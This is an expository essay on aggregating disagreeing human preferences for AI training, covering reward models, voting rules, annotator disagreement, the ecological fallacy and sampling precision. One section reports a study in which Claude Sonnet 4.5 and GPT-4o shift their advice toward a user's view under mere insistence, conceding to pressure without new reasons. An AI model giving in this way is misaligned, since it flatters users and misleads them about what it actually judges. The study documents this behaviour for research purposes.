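Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets where several people had judged each pair of responses. Raters disagreed on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of the disputed pairs and marked every cause they found, so one pair could have several. The most common cause was how long the response should be, which came up in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Formatting came up in 20% and 32%, ambiguous prompts in 20% and 22%, and errors in only 14% and 24%.

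So most of this disagreement isn't error, but most of it isn't about values either. The clearest disagreements about values were over whether or how a model should refuse a request. Developers will find little in ordinary preference data about how people differ over honesty or respect.

Asking annotators to review their answers later helps separate mistakes from real differences. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalysed 500 items where four annotators had judged whether one sentence follows from another and explained why. Two months after labelling the items, the same annotators had reviewed all the labels and explanations without knowing whose they were. The fitted models imply that a typical annotator disagreed with the consensus about 18% of the time but later rejected only about 7% of their own labels. The annotators therefore stood by many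 answers that a majority vote would have treated as errors.

Whether annotators departed from the consensus depended mainly on the item, but whether they rejected their own labels depended almost entirely on the annotator. The second result is shaky because there were only four annotators. A developer could still show raters in the coworker case the same pair again. Those who switch sides were probably guessing, and those who don't can say whether they disagree about the meeting or about what matters.

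### What the standard reward model does with a split

Reward models usually follow the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response a single score for all raters and predicts their choices from the gap between two responses' scores. This works well if raters differ only through random slips, because the slips average out. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied choices that also depend on "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a choice but that the reward model doesn't receive, such as the rater's identity. They proved that the scores then rank responses by their average chance of beating another response, which is a voting rule called Borda count.

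If a response wins more often than its score predicts, raising its score improves the fit. In the best fit, then, every response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the order of the scores must match the order of the win rates. The proof assumes unlimited data, evenly sampled pairs and a model that can give any response any score.

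Suppose 55% of raters rank speaking up in the meeting (A) first, then a private word (B), then a vague hint (C). The other 45% rank B first, then C, then A.

| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Sum of win rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: speak up | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| B: private word | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| C: hint | 0.45 | 0 | – | 0.45 |

B wins although most people put A first. If the developer removes C, the hint, A beats B by 55 to 45. Including C therefore changes the winner, even though it is nobody's first choice. The fitted scores also overstate support for B. They put B about 0.53 above A, which implies that 63% of raters prefer B to A, when only 45% do.

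The result also depends on how often the model writes each response. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research that applies voting theory to AI training, warns that near-copies of one answer can change the scores of the others. In the example, B wins if hints make up more than a tenth of the sampled responses, and A wins if they make up less. A model that keeps rephrasing the same hint could therefore change the assistant's advice without any rater changing their mind. Developers can give less weight to responses that resemble many others, but they must then choose how to measure resemblance.

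Some developers collect several judgments of each pair of responses and keep only the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, this replaces Borda count with the Copeland rule, which counts how many head-to-head contests a response wins. A wins both of its contests by 55 to 45, so it now gets the highest score, reversing the result under Borda count.

Raters who understood the rule could exploit it. If the 55% pretended to like the hint better than the private word, B's total would fall to 0.90 and C's would rise to 1.00, so A would have the highest total, 1.10. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that raters can have an incentive to misreport in this way. Paid raters who work alone probably know too little about each other's answers to try it, but an organised group of users might.

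### When a compromise is the right answer

Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda count favours broadly acceptable responses over divisive ones. In the example, nobody ranks the private word last, while 45% rank speaking up last. That is a good argument for B if a whole team has to share one office assistant with one rule about mistakes.

The argument for compromise is weak when people can have different answers. If each user has their own assistant, giving everyone the compromise answer B denies most of them their first choice, and those who prefer B could have had it anyway. Halpern and colleagues also mention the classic criticism that Borda count favors bland options over distinctive ones, which would be a drawback for poems and jokes. Compromise can also undermine a normative baseline. If some raters want the truth and others want a comforting lie, a misleading half-truth might have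 the widest appeal.

Whether the compromise is worth it also depends on how much people care, which comparisons don't measure. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant for college applicants, most of whom come from well-off families. These users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the assistant to mention it less. Suppose that mentioning it makes 80% of users worse off by one point each and the other 20% better off by ten points each. Mentioning it would then raise the average by 1.2 points, but 80% of users would still prefer the answer that leaves it out.

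A 50–50 split between A and B might mean that nobody cares much or that each half would be appalled by the other's choice. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per rater isn't enough to tell these cases apart. Two are enough under certain assumptions. The time people take to answer may also indicate how strongly they feel.

In practice, a reward model might not reach the compromise. It scores every response with the same parameters, so fitting one comparison better can make it fit another worse. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that such a model can rank one response above another even when every rater prefers the second. The proof does not show how common this is.

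### Can a model tell where people disagree?

Ideally, a reward model would give two responses similar scores when people disagree about which is better. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested reward models from 2024 and found that the gap between the scores was about as large when raters were divided as when they agreed.

One measure used by Zhang, Wang and colleagues is the chance that a model treats a randomly chosen pair of responses that divided raters as closer than a randomly chosen pair they agreed on. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, whether they were trained on the majority's choice or on every rater's. The researchers then trained a model to predict a mean and a variance for each response. It scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and predicted which response a rater would choose as well as the Bradley–Terry models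 did.

AI judges had a similar problem. On MultiPref, a judge declared a winner about as often when people disagreed about a pair of answers (73.8%) as when they agreed (73.1%). When a request was ambiguous, AI judges gave answers that covered several interpretations an average of 8.48 out of 10, but gave answers that asked for clarification only 6.94. An assistant that asked how the coworker usually takes criticism might therefore get a lower score.

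*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) recommends training on the share of raters who chose each label instead of the majority's choice, which preserves a 55–45 split. But *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that a Bradley–Terry model can express the split only as a smaller gap between scores, which could also mean that everyone finds the two responses about equally good.

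Adding a variance doesn't fully solve this. If each response has a mean score r and a spread s, the model predicts:

P(B preferred to A) = Φ((r(B) − r(A)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the ratio into a probability. Doubling every r and every s leaves all the predictions unchanged, so comparisons alone don't determine the size of the spread. Fang and colleagues therefore add two labels per response, recording whether it passes a low threshold and a high one. In one experiment, this raised accuracy on RewardBench, a test of reward models, from 71.7% with Bradley–Terry to between 78.4% and 82.1%.

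The gain did not appear on a second benchmark, where two versions of the method scored 56.3% and 58.2%, compared with 59.3% for Bradley–Terry. The extra labels came from other AI models, so the spread may partly reflect those models' judgments. When Fang and colleagues penalised responses with a wide spread, they got better results, as measured by a stronger reward model. An assistant trained that way would probably avoid contested advice, which is a substantive choice about how to treat disagreement.

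Minority judgments are hard to recover even in simpler tasks. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) compares hate-speech classifiers trained on majority labels, on the share of annotators who chose each label, and with a separate output for each annotator. With all three methods, about 70% of predictions on posts that divided the annotators matched the majority. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) reports that models trained to detect sexism in Arabic comments using such shares were only slightly better than a simple word-frequency method at finding the comments people disagreed about. Neither study tested an assistant, but both suggest that keeping minority votes in the data doesn't ensure that a model learns from them.

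### Keeping more than one view

Developers can keep several views instead of looking for a better single score. Researchers often use three categories that Sorensen and colleagues proposed in 2024: Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism. The table adds two more approaches and lists the level each seems to suit best.

| Approach | In the coworker case | Level it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Overton: show the range of reasonable views | Explain the case for speaking up, for a private word and for a hint | Situational, when people dispute the norm; universal, when the baseline leaves a question open |
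| Steerable: follow a stated perspective | Advise as someone who puts honesty first | Individual, or cultural if the user names a culture |
| Distributional: match the shares of opinion | Recommend speaking up in 55% of conversations and a private word in 45% | Cultural |
| Protect the worst-off group | Choose the rule that is least bad for whoever likes it least | Universal, or a rule that a team must share |
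| Separate models for groups | Train one model on frank raters and one on tactful raters | Cultural, or individual if the groups are small |

#### Overton pluralism

The Overton window is the range of views that people consider acceptable in public debate. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) separates two measures:

coverage = views found in both the answer and the human reference set / views in the reference set

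validity = views found in both the answer and the human reference set / views in the answer

Suppose people support A, B and C, and the assistant suggests A, B, a complaint to the coworker's manager and a lie about the figure. The assistant covers two of the three supported views, and only two of its four suggestions are valid. Both counts depend on who decided which views belong in the reference set. If some people think lying to a coworker is reasonable, only a normative baseline can exclude the lie from that set.

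A neutral answer doesn't necessarily represent a range of viewpoints. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites research in which answers that represented more viewpoints tended to score lower on political neutrality. A cautious middle position may leave people on both sides feeling unrepresented.

Developers can also make the test easier to pass. One benchmark has an AI judge decide whether a particular user would feel that a response represents their view. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead has the judge check whether the response contains at least one perspective that matches the user's. This is fairer to responses that list several views, but it also lets a response pass with a single matching paragraph, even if the rest dismisses the user's view.

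#### Steerable and distributional pluralism

A steerable assistant lets users choose whose perspective it answers from, such as their colleagues', but this doesn't help users who never think to ask.

Matching the shares of opinion is useful for simulating a survey, or for writing stories whose characters shouldn't all think alike, but it's a strange way to give advice. If 55% of users favour A and 45% favour B, an assistant that recommends them at random in those proportions will match the user's view only 50.5% of the time (0.55² + 0.45²). Recommending A to everyone would match it 55% of the time.

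Ordinary training also makes a model less likely to match the shares. In the ideal case, the usual method makes a response's probability proportional to its original probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the response's score and β measures how strongly the training favours high scores. If the model originally wrote A, B and C equally often, the scores from the example would make B appear in about 55% of answers when β is 1, and about 93% when β is 5. A response with a moderately higher score can therefore almost entirely replace the one that most people put first.

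For open-ended writing, developers may not know in advance which views to count. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) compares models' writing directly with individual people's responses, without sorting them into fixed categories. This can reveal that models leave certain events or relationships out of stories, which a list of opinions would not show.

#### The worst-off group

Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but the first answer is better under a rule that protects the worst-off and under Nash welfare, which multiplies people's utilities instead of adding them (2 × 2 is greater than 3 × 1). Both rules would also give the low-income applicants' large benefit from the Pell Grant information more weight than a vote count would.

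These rules need a measure of how much people gain or lose, and they protect only the people the developer counts. The worst-off group isn't always the one with the best claim. If the senior men in an office want to keep the exclusive right to correct others, they may lose the most from equal treatment. A worst-group rule could then favour them unless a normative baseline has already excluded that preference.

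#### Separate models

Separate models avoid the compromise in the example, since the frank group gets A and the tactful group gets B. Developers can group raters by demographics or by their pattern of choices. Halpern and colleagues also describe a method that skips the grouping and fits a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the overall split. Within each group, though, the model may still produce a compromise that few of its users rank first.

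Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, also build a set of models without knowing who belongs to which group. They start with many random candidate models and go through the recorded preferences in a random order. At each preference, they keep only the models that rank the pair correctly, or all of them if none does. When one model remains or the preferences run out, they save one of the remaining models and repeat the process in a new order. They then alter the saved models slightly and start another round.

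In the coworker case, putting a frank rater's choice first would eliminate every candidate model that ranks the private word above speaking up. Putting a tactful rater's choice first would do the opposite, so both kinds of model would survive over many rounds.

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues prove that, if the data contain no noise, the best model for each group is Pareto-optimal, meaning roughly that no other model satisfies the same preferences and more. Real data are noisy, so the method could protect mistaken clicks as well as minority views. They report that it outperformed competing methods in simple simulated worlds, robotics and the detection of harmful chatbot responses. In the chatbot test, the "groups" were two goals, helpfulness and harmlessness, rather than groups of people.

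Their approach does preserve who disagrees with each response, which a mean and a variance do not. If a model predicts only how much each response divides people, we can't tell whether the same people lose every time. For example, an assistant might side with frank users about both meetings and emails, or it might side with them about meetings and with the other users about emails. The spreads could be the same in both cases, but siding with the same users twice is less fair.

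### Disagreement within a conversation

Suppose an assistant tells frank users to speak up and tactful users to wait. Across all users, its advice matches the 55–45 split, yet nobody hears the case for the other side. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) argue in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* that this defeats the purpose of pluralism. They want disagreement to stay visible in each conversation and the assistant to change its position in response to reasons, not pressure.

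They tested this with 198 two-turn conversations about health, money, civic life, relationships, work and disputed facts. In each one, the user first asks for guidance and states a view, then insists on a stronger version of it without new evidence or arguments. Three annotators from outside the research team coded the answers.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (198 conversations) | GPT-4o (100 conversations) |
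|---|---|---|
| Second answer moves towards the user's view | 73.2% | 81.4% |
| Revisions based on reasons | 18.4% | 11.2% |
| Revisions that simply give in to pressure | 49.1% | 62.3% |

The models gave in most readily on interpersonal and professional questions, which include the coworker case. They kept their answers more often when the user's claim could be checked. Claude called its view only one of several in 24.7% of first answers but 11.6% of second answers.

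Vishwarupe and colleagues call the study illustrative, and it has some problems. A third of the users' claims were broadly correct, so moving towards the user wasn't always a mistake. The users never offered a good argument, so the study can't show whether the models respond to pressure more than to reasons. The annotators also had to code ambiguous revisions as giving in, which probably makes the reported rate too high, although Vishwarupe and colleagues call it a lower bound.

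The study's summary score is also hard to interpret. For each second answer, it multiplies three numbers between 0 and 1: whether the answer acknowledges that its perspective is limited, whether it names the conflict with other views, and how well it justifies holding or changing its position. An answer that doesn't acknowledge its limits therefore scores 0. Only 11.6% of Claude's second answers acknowledged them, so its average shouldn't exceed 0.116, but the reported average is 0.21. Some conversations may have been left out of the calculation, although the description of the study suggests that all of them qualified. The separate percentages are therefore better evidence than the combined score.

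An individualist can reply that the user has the right to decide and may not want to hear the other side again. That's a good reason not to lecture the user, but it doesn't justify the assistant claiming to be persuaded by an argument the user never made. A steerable assistant can give the frank advice a user asked for and still mention once why a colleague might prefer to talk in private.

People may also disagree about what counts as a reason. Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators' standards could favour published evidence over lived experience or Indigenous knowledge, and they suggest reporting results under several standards. In the coworker case, most standards would probably lead to the same result. The assistant has a reason to change its advice if the user adds that the coworker has asked colleagues to point out her mistakes immediately, but not if the user only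 repeats that they are right. Even then, it can still help the user word the correction.

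## Matching data, training and evaluation to the level claimed

A coworker may ask colleagues to point out her mistakes immediately, even though her team corrects people privately and most people in her country prefer to hint. Nobody could infer any one of these facts from the other two. A developer who gathers evidence at one level and claims success at another is relying on that kind of inference.

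Dönmez and Falenska ask researchers to name the level they target and to match data collection, training and evaluation to it. The most accessible evidence often comes from a different level. For example, a researcher studying the situational norms of a user's team can find national surveys of cultural patterns, but almost nobody has asked the team what it expects.

### From groups to individuals

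Sociologists had this problem long before AI developers did, because they often had figures for areas when they wanted to know about people. *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (Robinson, 1950) used the 1930 US census to check whether figures for areas could substitute for figures on individuals.

Among people aged ten or over, 9.9% of the foreign-born were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of the native-born. But states with more foreign-born residents had less illiteracy. The table gives the correlations, along with those for race.

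| Unit of comparison | Foreign birth and illiteracy | Being Black and illiteracy |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | +0.118 | +0.203 |
| States | −0.526 | +0.773 |
| Nine large regions | −0.619 | +0.946 |

The sign changes because immigrants tended to settle in states where native-born people were more literate. Concluding from the state figures that immigrants read better than natives would be an ecological fallacy, which means inferring something about individuals from a pattern that holds only between groups. In 2011, Te Grotenhuis, Eisinga and Subramanian found that Robinson had used the wrong state data, but the corrected figure for foreign birth is −0.46, so his point still holds.

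The correlations for race keep the same sign but grow as the units get larger. Averaging over a large group removes most of the differences between its members, so any remaining correlation looks stronger. A cultural map built from country averages can likewise make two values seem to occur together almost always, even though many people hold one without the other.

Robinson also worked out how the correlations are related. Rearranged, his formula is:

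individual correlation = √(b₁ × b₂) × correlation between groups + √((1 − b₁) × (1 − b₂)) × average correlation within groups

Here b₁ and b₂ are the shares of each trait's variation that lie between groups. Suppose people in countries that prize harmony more report much less open criticism, with a correlation of −0.8 across countries, but the two traits are unrelated within countries. If a tenth of the variation in each lies between countries, the correlation across individuals is only 0.1 × −0.8, or −0.08. A correlation of +0.1 within countries would be enough to cancel it. An assistant that learned a user prizes harmony could then conclude almost nothing about whether that user criticises people openly.

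### How much values differ between countries

A country's average is therefore a better guide for advising an individual when a larger share of the variation lies between countries. *Whence differences in value priorities?* (Fischer and Schwartz, 2011) examined this share in three datasets, each with a different measure of values. The datasets covered students and teachers in 67 countries, representative samples from 19 European countries, and World Values Survey samples from 62 countries, with almost 170,000 responses in all.

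Fischer and Schwartz found more consensus than disagreement across countries about which values matter most, and they conclude that this refutes strong claims that culture determines values. Values concerning autonomy, relatedness and competence ranked high nearly everywhere. They also ruled out the possibility that the surveys hid real differences because people judged themselves against their compatriots or used the answer scales differently.

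The usual measure of the share between countries is the intraclass correlation:

share between countries = variance between countries / (variance between countries + variance within countries)

When the share is small, country averages can still differ, but they don't support confident guesses about individuals. Suppose the share is 10% for some value, and one country is a standard deviation above the average country while another is a standard deviation below it. If scores follow a normal distribution, a random person from the first country will score higher than a random person from the second about 68% of the time, compared with 50% if the countries had the same average.

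Fischer and Schwartz found that only conformity values looked like good candidates for values that members of a culture share. This exception matters for the coworker because conformity values include politeness. A user's country may therefore be a better guide to how much they mind upsetting people than to how much they value honesty, but it still wouldn't identify the user who would rather speak up.

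### From individuals to groups

The opposite inference, from individuals to groups, can also fail. In the 2004 US presidential election, George W. Bush won 62% of voters with incomes over $200,000 and 36% of those with incomes of $15,000 or less. Yet he won the 15 poorest states, and his opponent, John Kerry, won nine of the 11 richest.

Epidemiologists call this mistake the individualistic fallacy. Idrovo (2011), in *Three Criteria for Ecological Fallacy*, notes that some researchers consider it as important to recognise as the ecological fallacy. *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* argues that warnings about the ecological fallacy have encouraged the mistaken assumption that associations between individual traits are always closer to the truth.

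In AI alignment, the individualistic fallacy is a particular risk for claims about norms. A developer can know every team member's private preference and still get the team's norm wrong, because the norm also depends on what members expect of each other. For instance, more data on the preferences of the landlords who misjudged their competitors would not have shown what the landlords believed about each other.

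### Do demographics predict a rater's judgment?

Developers often know a rater's age or gender but little else. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether such attributes help predict a rater's judgments. They point out that white raters may on average be more likely to label African-American English as toxic without this being true of every white rater.

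The study used 111,780 judgments by 5,002 Americans of whether online comments were toxic. The baseline model had one shared part that processes the comment and a small separate layer for each rater that predicts that rater's label. The researchers then added layers shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation, testing one attribute at a time. As a control, they shuffled the raters between groups, which kept the number of layers the same but made the groups meaningless.

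The table shows F1 scores for some of the groups, averaged over the toxic and non-toxic labels. A perfect score is 100.

| Raters | Individual layers only | With real groups | With shuffled groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Aged 18–24 | 59.4 | 60.4 | 60.5 |
| Non-binary people | 56.3 | 56.8 | 58.0 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The score for the youngest raters rose by a point when the model received their age group, but it rose by as much in the control, where the groups were random, so the extra layers probably explain the gain, if it is real. Only 23 raters were non-binary, and their scores varied so much between runs that a difference of a point or two means little.

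The experiment tested whether demographics help a model that has already seen a person's own judgments. Once a model has learned how a particular woman labels comments, the fact that she is a woman may add no useful information. Orlikowski and colleagues also caution that they used a small language model and a broad notion of toxicity. Group membership might matter more for comments that attack the rater's own group, or if the model used several attributes together.

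A later study included the case where a model is given a rater's demographics but not their identity. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) combined five datasets in which 2,614 people had rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. They trained Llama 3 8B to predict each rating from the text alone, or from the text plus the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), the rater's identification number, or both.

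When the model predicted how raters it had already seen would rate new texts, the demographic details helped a little and the rater's number helped much more. Adding the details to the number made no substantial difference. For raters the model had never seen, neither improved noticeably on the text alone. The number couldn't have helped there because the model had learned nothing about that rater, but the demographic details could have helped if the model had found a general link between them and people's ratings.

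The researchers then found that the gains from demographic details in the first test came mainly from raters with a unique combination of attributes. If a dataset contains only one Hispanic woman aged 40–44 with a college degree, that description identifies her as surely as an ID number would. The model had apparently learned about individual raters rather than about groups such as women, Hispanic people or graduates.

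So a developer who tests only on familiar raters could claim that the system understands demographic groups when it has mostly memorised individuals. The result would disappear when tested on new people. These findings also count against using demographics as a substitute for personalisation. They don't settle whether knowing a user's country helps, because neither study included country as an attribute, and rating a text is a different task from choosing advice.

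### Errors that an average hides

Averages can hide failure even when the data come from the right people. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, an October 2026 survey of the field, gives a hypothetical example with two equal-sized groups. In the coworker case, the groups could be engineers and sales staff, and the option could be an open correction.

| | People who favour it | Model's prediction | Error |
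|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 80% | 20% | 0.6 |
| Sales staff | 20% | 80% | 0.6 |
| Everyone | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The error is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in each answer's share. For the engineers, it is (|0.8 − 0.2| + |0.2 − 0.8|) / 2 = 0.6. The model matches the company-wide shares exactly but reverses them within each department.

The example shows only that this can happen, and a complete reversal is probably rare. A more likely failure is that the model ignores the department and predicts 50% for both, which would also match the company-wide figure exactly but be wrong by 30 percentage points in each department. Training can lose differences between settings in the same way. If 80% of a team favour a private word after weekly meetings but only 20% do at launch checks, a reward model that doesn't receive the setting will learn that opinion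 is evenly split, even though the data were collected for each setting.

Reporting each group's error would expose both failures, but the overall score can mislead in other ways. Suppose people choose a private word, an open correction and a hint in the proportions 70%, 20% and 10%, while a model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. The distance between the two distributions is only 0.1, yet the model leaves out the hint, which one person in ten prefers.

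Tests of whether a model can take on a group's perspective have a further weakness, because it's easy to mistake a large change for an accurate one. The October survey suggests this measure:

gain = distance from the group before steering − distance from the group after steering

Suppose 60% of a group favour open correction and the model predicts 50% by default, so the distance is 0.1. If naming the group moves the prediction to 95%, the model has responded, but the distance is now 0.35 and the gain is −0.25. A good test would also include questions that different groups answer similarly, because a model that predicts differences on those questions is producing stereotypes.

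Even a model that matches every group's answers may not have learned the reasons for them. It could predict that engineers favour open correction because it associates engineers with bluntness, when they favour it because small errors in their work are expensive. The model would then wrongly predict that engineers also favour open correction for errors that cost nothing.

### What published research specifies

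Research on alignment often leaves out the information readers need for checks like these. Dönmez and Falenska started with 37,260 abstracts of papers published between 2022 and 2025 in the ACL Anthology, the main archive for research on language technology. Keyword searches and automatic sorting by topic reduced these to 790. Three annotators then read the titles and abstracts and kept 281 papers that dealt with the social side of alignment in text-based systems.

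The annotators labelled each paper with the system behaviour it targeted, such as safety or fairness. The most common label was "underspecified", which they used when an abstract didn't clearly state a target. Papers often didn't make clear which population was relevant or how far the results were supposed to generalise. Some multilingual research treated a language as a stand-in for a community, which would put Brazilian and Portuguese users in the same culture.

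Abstracts are short, and some papers may state their target clearly later in the text. Dönmez and Falenska closely read all the papers on values, morals and culture, but in the other areas they read only representative papers and those that already looked ambiguous or underspecified. They don't report what percentage of papers fails to define a population, so "often" can't be made more precise. They also included only English-language papers from one research community, and their keywords may have missed relevant research that uses other terms.

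The October survey covered a narrower field. It sorted works by what a system should do with disagreement, using the three forms of pluralism, and by reference population, the people whose judgments define success. Of 70 works on pluralistic alignment and related topics, only 29 specified both clearly enough to be included in the table. Some appear in more than one cell, so the cell counts add up to 38.

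| What the system should do | Whole population | Country or region | Subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the range of supported views (Overton) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Follow a stated perspective (steerable) | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Match the shares of opinion (distributional) | 3 | 10 | 5 |

The seven works on steering towards a country include PLURAL (the dataset built from the Integrated Values Survey) and PACT (the test of norms against preferences).

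Two of the empty cells concern the range of views within a country or subgroup. No paper in this collection checks, for instance, whether a model can describe the views on open correction that Japanese employees themselves consider reasonable. The survey proposes a benchmark that would ask several well-sampled groups which views they find defensible and record their disagreements. The third empty cell, steering towards a whole population, is weaker evidence of a gap because it depends more on how one classifies the papers.

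*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* states that its counts describe only the works found under its own rules, not the whole field. A work outside the table isn't necessarily vague, since the 70 include research from neighbouring areas that wasn't meant to represent a population. The table also has no column for three of the four levels in the coworker case: individual personalisation (deliberately excluded), the norms of a particular setting, and a normative baseline. A subgroup such as "women under 30" isn't a setting, because its members may never meet.

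### One case at four levels

The next table shows how a developer could specify the coworker case at each level. Other questions and procedures would also be defensible.

| | Individual | Situational | Cultural | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | "Which advice would you want to follow?" | "What do your colleagues do here, and what do they think one should do?" | "How should someone tell a colleague about an error?" | "Does this advice deceive anyone or expose them to serious harm?" |
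| Whom to ask | The user, about many situations | Everyone on the team | A random sample of working adults in the country | People able to recognise the harm, including those it would fall on |
| Aggregation rule | None across people | A norm exists only if most members report both expectations, counted separately for each setting | Keep the share of each answer, weighted to the population | No vote; discard advice that breaks the rule |
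| Test | New situations, compared with a model of the average user | New cases in the same team, including a launch check | New survey answers, overall and by group, compared with other countries' | Cases where the user, the team and the culture all favour breaking the rule |
| Claim the result permits | The assistant predicts what this user would choose about feedback at work | The assistant follows this team's present norm | The assistant matches how working adults in this country answer | The assistant kept this rule in a stated share of tests |

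Each of these claims is only as precise as the sample behind it. For a simple random sample of n people, of whom a share p give a certain answer, the usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The margin of error is widest when opinion is evenly split, at about 20 percentage points either way for 25 respondents, 10 for 100 and 3 for 1,200.

#### Individual

At the individual level, the developer samples situations rather than people. Suppose the user judges 25 new situations, and the personal model correctly predicts 18 of the choices while a model of the average user predicts 15. The personal model's lead (72% against 60%) is only three choices, which could easily be luck.

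Most users won't judge hundreds of situations, so developers usually combine results from many users. A thousand users making 25 choices each would show quite precisely whether personalisation helps on average. But that is a claim about the method, and it could be true even if the method made predictions worse for a quarter of the users. To tell a particular user that the assistant knows what they want, the developer needs evidence about that user.

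If the claim is about considered preferences rather than momentary ones, the developer also has to ask the user again later.

#### Situational

A team of 12 is small enough to ask everyone. If they all answer, the result for that team has no sampling error, although some members may be cautious about describing their boss's habits. If seven report a norm of private correction and five don't, a sensible rule might be to record that the team has no clear norm rather than treat the seven as right.

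Training also has to preserve the setting. The developer can describe the setting in every comparison, then change only that description in the test. An assistant that has learned the norm should recommend speaking privately after the weekly meeting but speaking up during the launch check. If its advice is the same in both settings, it has probably learned a general preference for tact.

A company may want to claim more, for example that its assistant follows office norms throughout a country. It then has to sample offices as well as people. Colleagues influence each other, so 100 people from one office are less informative than 100 people from different offices. Survey researchers estimate the loss like this:

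effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of people per office and ρ is the share of variation that lies between offices. If 1,200 people come from 12 offices and ρ is 0.1, the effective sample size is 1,200 / (1 + 99 × 0.1), or about 110. The margin of error is then about 9 points instead of 3.

#### Cultural

A developer who surveys 1,200 randomly chosen adults can estimate national opinion to within about 3 percentage points. Estimates become much less precise when the developer checks subgroups for errors that the national figure hides. Dividing the sample by three age groups, two genders and two levels of education gives 12 groups of about 100 people, each with a margin of error of 10 points. Dividing it further by four regions leaves 25 people per group and a margin of 20 points.

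An error of 0.6 would be obvious even in the smallest of these groups, but an error of 0.1 would not. When comparing two groups of 100, the developer should also allow for error in both. The margin for the difference is about 14 points, so a survey in which 55% of women and 45% of men favour open correction doesn't show that the genders differ, and an assistant trained to reproduce that gap might be learning noise.

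The test should use questions that were not in the training data, since tests of models' cultural values are sensitive to wording. It should also compare the model's answers with those of people in other countries, because training may only have moved the model away from its default, as may have happened with PLURAL.

#### Universal

For normative baselines, people mainly help by identifying harm. A nurse can tell whether waiting until after a meeting to correct a drug dose would endanger someone, and people who have been publicly humiliated can describe how it affected them. Their answers help the developer apply a rule, but the rule still applies even if most of them would tolerate breaking it.

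The developer then samples difficult requests. A thorough test would include a user who insists on reassuring the coworker, colleagues who would all tell the same lie, and a culture in which people consider the lie kind. When n independent tests contain no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n. So if the assistant refuses to help with the lie in all 300 tests, it could still help in up to about 1% of similar conversations, or 10,000 in a million.

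The tests also support claims only about requests like those tested. An assistant that refuses to tell an obvious lie may still agree to write a misleading summary of the meeting.

A layered assistant would need all four kinds of evidence and separate tests of conflicts between the levels, because it could correctly identify the user's preference, the team's norm, the country's habits and the rule against deception, and still act on the wrong one. Developers would have to say in advance which level should prevail.

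### A mismatch and how to notice it

Suppose a developer shows 1,200 working adults pairs of answers about office mistakes and asks which advice they would rather receive. In the coworker case, 60% choose speaking up, with a margin of error of 3 points. The developer trains the assistant on these choices and tests it on new pairs judged by the same people. The assistant picks the majority's answer 95% of the time, and the developer announces that the assistant "follows workplace norms".

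The claim is about situational norms, but the question was about individual preferences. The large sample and small margin of error don't correct this mismatch, and the excellent test result couldn't reveal it because the test used the same question.

The developer could detect the problem by asking 100 employees of one company two questions. When asked the original question, 60% again choose speaking up, but only 30% choose it when asked what most of their colleagues would consider appropriate. The 30-point gap is much too large to be sampling error, and it can't come from a difference between this company and the country, because the same 100 people answered both questions. The assistant has learned what people would like and is advising users to do something that most of their colleagues expect others to disapprove of.

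The developer could keep the assistant and change the claim to "recommends what most working adults say they would prefer", or keep the claim and collect new data about expectations in particular settings. Another 10,000 answers to the original question would narrow the margin of error but would not fix the mismatch between the data and the claim.

The expectations might be mistaken, as the landlords' were. An assistant could tell users both figures, which would be more useful than silently following either.

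### Why opinion can't validate a baseline

A developer who measures the wrong preference, norm or cultural pattern can fix the mistake by asking the right people better questions. A normative baseline is different because it isn't a claim about what anyone thinks. Suppose 70% of a representative sample say it's fine to assure the coworker that the wrong figure was right. This is the evidence the developer needs at the cultural level, but it doesn't show whether people should accept such a lie, which is the question at the universal level.

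Surveying everyone on Earth would eliminate sampling error, but the result would still only describe what people accept. The developer also can't rely on polls only when they are favourable. If 70% agreement proved that lying to the coworker was wrong, a later survey with the opposite result would prove that it was permissible. The baseline would then stop protecting people when they need it most, once most others no longer care about them.

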